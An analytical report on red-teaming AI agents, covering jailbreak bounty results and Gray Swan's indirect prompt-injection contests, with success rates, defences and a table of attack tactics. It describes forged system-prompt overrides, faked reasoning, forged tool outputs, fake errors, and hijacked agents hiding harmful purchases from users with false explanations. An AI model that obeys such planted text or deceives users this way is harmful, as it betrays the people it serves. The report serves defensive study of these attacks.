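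FAR.AI and the UK testers got different results for GPT-5.6 Sol because they used different methods and tested different versions. FAR.AI used known techniques, which a developer can study in advance. The UK testers were experts working on one system, and they could invent new attacks and adjust them. They also attacked pre-launch versions, whereas FAR.AI tested the model after OpenAI had dealt with the attacks the UK testers reported.

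FAR.AI found nothing in 1,500 attempts. If more than about 0.2% of similar combinations worked, it would probably have found at least one. The result is much weaker evidence about new techniques, and FAR.AI calls its standard a floor and not a ceiling. The $14,200 is only a lower limit on the cost, because the search never succeeded. The result also doesn't rule out narrower attacks, such as the potential narrow jailbreak that led to the export controls on Fable 5 in June, because FAR.AI counted only methods that worked across most of an area.

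FAR.AI has also red-teamed versions of Anthropic's classifiers, so it has some prior connection to one of the companies it ranked. But the gap between the models is so large that small differences in how FAR.AI ran the tests are unlikely to explain it. The gap also limits what any one company's classifiers can achieve, because a person who cannot get an answer from Claude or GPT-5.6 Sol can take the same request to a less well-guarded model and may need less than $60 to find a working jailbreak.

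## Contests against AI agents

Someone attacking an agent usually wants it to do something, such as forward a file, cancel a booking or change a line of code, rather than just write something, as a chatbot would. An attacker who can't talk to the agent has to use an indirect prompt injection, for example by planting text in an email or a product review.

### What changes when a model has tools

An agent acts by writing a tool call, a command in a fixed format that ordinary software carries out. Attacks on agents are easier to grade because a program can check whether the agent ordered three packs of coffee, while judging a biology answer takes an expert. But these attacks are harder to filter, since an order for coffee looks harmless to a guard classifier.

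The damage an attack can do depends on what the agent is allowed to do. The security company Forcepoint, quoted in Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* (2026), considers a browser assistant low-risk if it can only summarise, but a high-impact target if it can send emails or make payments. Forcepoint and Google searched public web pages for planted instructions. Some were pranks, such as telling agents to "tweet like a bird", while others were meant to steal access keys or delete files. The number of malicious instructions Google found rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. Neither company found a sophisticated, coordinated campaign, so contest entrants are probably more skilled than most people who plant such text today.

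### From planted text to tool call

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a contest scenario in which a user asks an agent to buy one pack of a particular coffee. The attacker controls a note on the product page and wants the agent to buy three packs without telling the user.

| Stage | What happens | What could stop the attack | Drawback |
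|---|---|---|---|
| Planting | The attacker writes a note claiming that the page's size labels are wrong | The shop removes the note, or the agent visits only approved sites | Users want agents that can read pages nobody has vetted |
| Reading | The agent loads the page, and the note joins the user's request in the model's input | A classifier removes the note, or spotlighting marks it as outside material | A classifier may also remove information the agent needs |
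| Deciding | The model believes the note and chooses the three-pack | Training to ignore instructions in outside material | The note can look like a fact rather than an instruction |
| Acting | The agent places the order | A separate check compares the order with the request, a spending limit blocks it, or the user has to confirm it | Frequent confirmations make the agent less useful |
| Reporting | The agent tells the user it has bought the coffee | The user reads a log of the agent's actions | The order has already gone through, and logs are long |

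In the example that Dziemian and colleagues give, the agent ignored the note and bought one pack.

Filtering the documents an agent reads can severely reduce its ability to complete tasks. Help Net Security's *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (2026) describes a test on a small model with PromptGuard, a detector that discards any document it flags. PromptGuard blocked slightly more attacks than PIPETTE, a method that trains the agent to check whether each action serves the user's request. But under attack, the agent with PromptGuard completed the user's task only 16% of the time. The PIPETTE agent completed slightly more ordinary tasks than the original model, though attackers who rewrote their text over about 250 tries still broke up to 10% of 40 difficult cases.

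Developers can also combine defences. According to The Space Lab's *Claude Opus 5 Just Crushed AI Prompt Injection Attacks* (2026), 3.7% of attacks on Claude Opus 5 succeeded in Anthropic's browser test. After Anthropic added probes on what the model reads and a classifier that reviews risky actions before they happen, no attacks succeeded in 129 scenarios. Anthropic ran the test itself, and the result doesn't separate the effects of the two defences.

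Gray Swan's 2026 contest mainly tested the deciding stage. Dziemian and colleagues asked model providers to switch off any extra filters, so the results reflect the models' own resistance rather than that of a complete product.

### The 2025 agent challenge

*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou, Lin and colleagues, 2025) analyses the contest that Gray Swan ran in March and April 2025. Almost 2,000 people attacked 22 models in 44 simulated jobs, such as medical clerk, shopping assistant and calendar manager. Each agent had written rules and simulated tools. Entrants tried to make it leak confidential information, adopt a forbidden goal, produce prohibited content or take a prohibited action. They attacked either directly, by talking to the agent, or indirectly, by hiding instructions in data the agent would read. About 62,000 of the 1.8 million attempts succeeded, including at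 least one against every model for every target behaviour.

Some entrants came close to breaking every model on every behaviour by themselves. The organisers counted a break once per person, model and behaviour, so the highest possible score was 968 if all 22 models counted for all 44 behaviours. The top five people on Gray Swan's leaderboard tied at 924, which is 21 × 44. The tie suggests that they had achieved every break that counted towards the score.

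Indirect attacks had an average success rate of 27.1%, compared with 5.7% for direct attacks, possibly because developers have put more work into training models to refuse users than into training them to distrust documents. But each sample scenario in the paper uses only one of the two types of attack, so the difference may be partly because the indirect attacks had easier tasks.

The Decoder reported that attacks succeeded 12.7% of the time, which is the average for both routes together. But only 3.4% of all attempts succeeded, and Gray Swan gives rates for individual models between 1.47% and 6.49%. The 12.7% figure could be higher because it averages the success rates for different behaviours. For example, if entrants break an easy behaviour in 50 of 100 attempts and a hard one in 9 of 900, they succeed in 5.9% of attempts, but the average of the two rates is 25.5%.

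Some successful attacks exploited the graders. One task was to make an agent speak French, which its rules forbade, and an entrant got it to repeat "week-end" 100 times. Another task was to make an agent knowingly overcharge for insulin. An entrant convinced the agent that the insulin was ten times as concentrated, so the agent thought the higher price was fair.

Zou and colleagues single out three common tactics:

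- **System prompt overrides** imitate the operator's instructions. Some replace all the agent's rules, while others just add an exception to one of them. Versions of this tactic worked on every model and every behaviour.
- **Faux reasoning** imitates the model's private thoughts, as in Ye and colleagues' tests, and presents the request as already approved.
- **False session changes** make it look as if the conversation has restarted or the user's details have changed. For example, the agent might have been told that the user is a child, and the false session describes an adult.

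### The 2026 indirect injection contest

In the contest that Dziemian and colleagues analyse, all the attacks were indirect. A pilot covered four behaviours, and the main waves covered 37 others. The agents used office and household tools, wrote code, or operated a computer by looking at the screen and clicking. Entrants could see the conversation so far and knew exactly which action they had to cause, but they controlled only one piece of text, and the agent had only one turn to act on it. A real attacker would usually know less about the conversation but might be able to plant several pieces of text over time.

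To make the comparison between models fair, the organisers showed each entrant the 13 models under random names and randomly chose which model came first on the entrant's list, as the default. Most models had between 130 and 160 attackers. The organisers removed attacks that exactly copied earlier ones on the same model and behaviour, which left 271,588 attempts and 8,648 successes.

Gemini 2.5 Pro was the easiest model to hijack, with 8.5% of attempts succeeding. The rate was 4.8% for Kimi K2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot. Anthropic's models were the hardest to hijack, with rates of 1.3% for Claude Haiku 4.5, 1.0% for Sonnet 4.5 and 0.5% for Opus 4.5. Across all models, attacks succeeded more often on tool-using agents (4.8%) than on computer-operating agents (3.1%) or coding agents (2.5%). Dziemian and colleagues suggest that the coding scenarios may have looked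 more like the models' safety training because they used transcripts from real coding tools.

### Hiding the attack from the user

In most scenarios, entrants also had to keep the user from noticing the attack, because a user who learns that an agent has bought too much coffee, for example, can cancel the order. A program checked whether the agent had taken the harmful action, and a language model scored the agent's final reply from 0 to 10 on up to three criteria, including whether it revealed the attack. Some scenarios also required the agent to give the user a false explanation. Thirty-two of the 41 scenarios used both checks, and seven used only the check on the action.

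This requirement lowers the published success rates considerably. Gemini 2.5 Pro took the harmful action in about 16% of attempts, and roughly 53% of those also passed the check on the reply, which gives the published rate of 8.5%. For Opus 4.5, 23.7% of the harmful actions passed the check, so its published rate of 0.5% implies that it took the harmful action in about 2% of attempts. If the action would harm a company whether or not anyone noticed, the relevant rate is about four times the published one for Opus and twice the published one for Gemini.

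### Rates per attempt and per behaviour

Opus 4.5 resisted 99.5% of attempts, yet entrants broke it on 13 of the 37 behaviours, or 35%. Both figures are correct, but they answer different questions. Suppose two agents each face 1,000 attempts, spread evenly over ten behaviours:

| | Successful attempts | Where they fall | Rate per attempt | Rate per behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 10 | One on each behaviour | 1% | 100% |
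| Agent B | 50 | All on one behaviour | 5% | 10% |

Attacks on Agent A succeed one-fifth as often as attacks on Agent B, but they elicit ten times as many different harmful behaviours. A company could make Agent B much safer by removing one tool. A patient attacker can eventually elicit any of the ten behaviours from Agent A.

Opus 4.5 was more like Agent B than one might expect from its low rate of successful attacks per attempt. Entrants made about 12,000 attempts against it, an average of 324 for each of the 37 behaviours. If each attempt had an independent 0.5% chance of success, entrants would have had an 80% chance of breaking each behaviour (1 − 0.995³²⁴) and would have broken about 30. They broke only 13, so either some behaviours were much harder to break than others or entrants made most of their attempts on behaviours where attacks were already working.

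Beginners lower the success rate per attempt, and people who resubmit a working attack raise it, as in the contest that Nasr and colleagues ran. Gray Swan removed only exact copies, so an attack with one word changed still counted as new. Successes against each model grew roughly in line with attempts throughout the contest. Dziemian (2026), in *Your AI Agent Can Be Compromised. You'd Never Know*, takes this steady growth as a sign that more effort always produced more breaks. It could also mean that entrants kept submitting variations of attacks they had already found.

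The success rate per behaviour rises with the number of attempts, so the 2025 result of 100% for every model doesn't show which was safest. For a more useful comparison, Zou and colleagues fixed the number of attempts and replayed 4,700 successful attacks from the contest on 19 models. The success rate was between 20% and 60%, depending on the model, with one attack per behaviour, and close to 100% for most models with ten.

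Developers report their results in different ways. VentureBeat's *Anthropic browser agent hijacked 31 percent before safeguards engaged* compares their safety documents from spring 2026. Anthropic gave attack success rates after 1, 10 and 100 attempts on the Gray Swan benchmark, while OpenAI gave a single score for GPT-5.5 on known attacks. The number of attempts matters even for a very resistant model. Opus 5's attack success rate on a newer Gray Swan benchmark is 0.2% after one attempt and 2.0% after 15, according to The Space Lab. GPT-5.6 Sol's rate is 20.0% after 15 attempts.

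Dziemian argues that even a 0.5% success rate is a serious risk, because agents may process thousands of outside inputs a day. But that rate comes from deliberate attacks by people who could see the conversation, and most emails are not attacks. If an agent read 10,000 emails a day and ten were attacks of this quality, there would be about one hidden hijacking every 20 days. The argument is stronger when one attacker targets many agents. Someone who sent one such email to each of 10,000 agents could expect about 50 successes, though probably fewer in practice, since they would not know what each agent was doing.

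### Attacks that work on several models

An attacker can develop an attack on one model and use it on another. Dziemian and colleagues tested this by trying 2,679 successful attacks on all 13 models in the contest and on two others. The 44 attacks that had broken Opus 4.5 succeeded between 44% and 81% of the time on the other models. Attacks that had broken Qwen3 VL, one of the weakest models, never worked on Opus 4.5 and worked only 1% of the time on Sonnet 4.5. Zou and colleagues had also found in 2025 that attacks on the more resistant models were the most likely to work elsewhere. In the talk *Current State of AI Agent Security*, Zou said that 15% to 50% of attacks transfer between models.

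Dziemian and colleagues suggest that attacks strong enough to beat good safety training exploit a basic weakness that models share in how they follow instructions. Simpler explanations could explain part of the effect. The attacks that broke Opus covered only a minority of behaviours, which may be the easiest to elicit from any model. Entrants could also adapt an attack from one model to the next, so some of the attacks that broke Opus may already have worked on weaker models. Finally, results from a single run are noisy, and many attacks failed when the researchers repeated them on the model each had originally broken.

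Some attacks also work on many behaviours with only small changes. In the most successful template in 2026, the attacker told the agent it was in a simulation and presented a fake control panel. One person submitted 63 nearly identical versions, which covered 21 of the 41 behaviours and nine models. In the 2025 contest, a one-message template broke 58% of behaviours on Gemini 1.5 Flash and 33% on Llama 3.3 70B. These templates are the closest thing agent contests have to the universal jailbreaks that bounties pay for. They also show that a contest's results can depend heavily on one inventive entrant.

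*Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*, from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), also stresses that attacks transfer one way, from stronger models to weaker ones. Attacks copied from weaker models are therefore a poor test of a strong one.

### Size and capability

Larger and more capable models were not reliably safer. In the 2025 contest, GPT-4.5 was about ten times the size of GPT-4o and did better on capability tests, but it wasn't correspondingly harder to attack. The small reasoning models o3-mini and o4-mini had similar capabilities, but attacks succeeded against them at very different rates. Longer thinking made Claude 3.7 Sonnet slightly harder to attack and barely helped o3-mini.

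Dziemian and colleagues compared attack success rates with models' scores on GPQA Diamond, a set of science questions. More capable models tended to be slightly harder to attack, but the correlation was weak (r = −0.31) and, with only 13 models, could easily be due to chance. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2 both scored around 85%, but attacks on Gemini succeeded almost twice as often. Within the Claude family, however, each more capable model was also more resistant. In both papers, models from the same developer tended to be similarly resistant, which suggests that training methods affect resistance more than general ability does.

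### Tactics old and new

Many tactics that work on agents come from attacks on chatbots. Dziemian and colleagues used language models to sort the 2026 attempts into 27 strategies. The table gives each strategy's success rate across all models.

| Tactic against agents | Success rate | Counterpart in attacks on chat models |
|---|---|---|
| Forging the model's private reasoning | 4.3% | The same tactic |
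| Promising rewards or threatening punishment | 4.0% | Emotional or urgent framing |
| Inventing earlier messages from the user and the agent | 3.7% | Escalation, folded into one text |
| Presenting the task as a game or simulation | 3.7% | Role-play and fiction |
| Forging the output of a tool | 3.7% | None |
| Faking an error that the agent must repair | 3.7% | None |
| Claiming to be the user or an administrator | 3.4% | Claimed authority |
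| Encoding or hiding the text | 3.4% | Ciphers and encodings |
| Setting a condition that triggers the action later | 3.2% | None |
| Telling the agent to act silently | 3.0% | None |
| Giving ordinary words new meanings | 1.9% | Code words |

The differences near the top of the table are small. The overall success rate was 3.2%. A typical attempt combined about four strategies, so the table can't show how much each one contributed. One person making thousands of similar attempts could also shift a strategy's rate.

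The new tactics exploit the routine of an agent's work, in which tools fail and error messages indicate what to do next. A false error message therefore gives the agent an apparently sensible reason to act. Chatbots have no comparable stream of trusted technical text. Zico Kolter, Gray Swan's chief scientist, says that attackers increasingly use long passages resembling code, which models mistake for genuine instructions (iAfrica, *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*).

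An attacker who can't reply to the agent has to escalate differently. One way is to plant an invented conversation in which a user gradually agrees to the action. Ye and colleagues found that models judge who is speaking by how the text sounds, which helps explain why this can work.

Code words did worse than most tactics, even though they were among the best against Anthropic's classifiers. In a bounty, the attacker can use an answer written in code words, but an agent has to make a real tool call with the real file name or address. Code words can therefore help only in the incoming text, and the contest had no separate filters for that text to get past. They might help more against a product that scans incoming documents.

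Forged reasoning quickly became less effective against OpenAI's models. An early version of GPT-Red used it to fool GPT-5.1 more than 95% of the time, but the rate is below 10% on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI trained on GPT-Red's attacks, according to Help Net Security's *GPT-Red beat human red teamers on a prompt injection test* (2026). Most models in the 2026 contest had their own reasoning switched off, so it is unclear how well forged reasoning would have worked if that setting had been on.

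### The autumn 2026 contest

As of 4 December 2026, Gray Swan does not appear to have published results from its $300,000 contest of October and November. On 1 December it launched the Frontier Hazard Tracker, a public set of 17 benchmarks that includes indirect prompt injection. Gray Swan (2026) says it pays for these evaluations itself and controls what it publishes, although it also does private testing for AI developers.

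The tracker measures how often at least one of 15 attacks succeeds against an agent. iAfrica reports that Google's Gemini 4 Argon did best, at 2.3%, and that Nvidia's open-weight Nemotron 3.5 Super VL did worst, at 94.3%. Fakti's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* reports 64.7% for Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro. Google has moved from last place in the earlier contest, with Gemini 2.5 Pro, to first on the tracker. Its models had already improved by Gemini 3 Pro. When Dziemian and colleagues replayed attacks, 16% succeeded against Gemini 3 Pro, compared with 45% against Gemini 2.5 Pro.

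Gray Swan gives developers the contest attacks on their own models, and they can use those attacks for training. Low scores on similar attacks therefore have the same weakness as GPT-5.6's results against saved human attacks.
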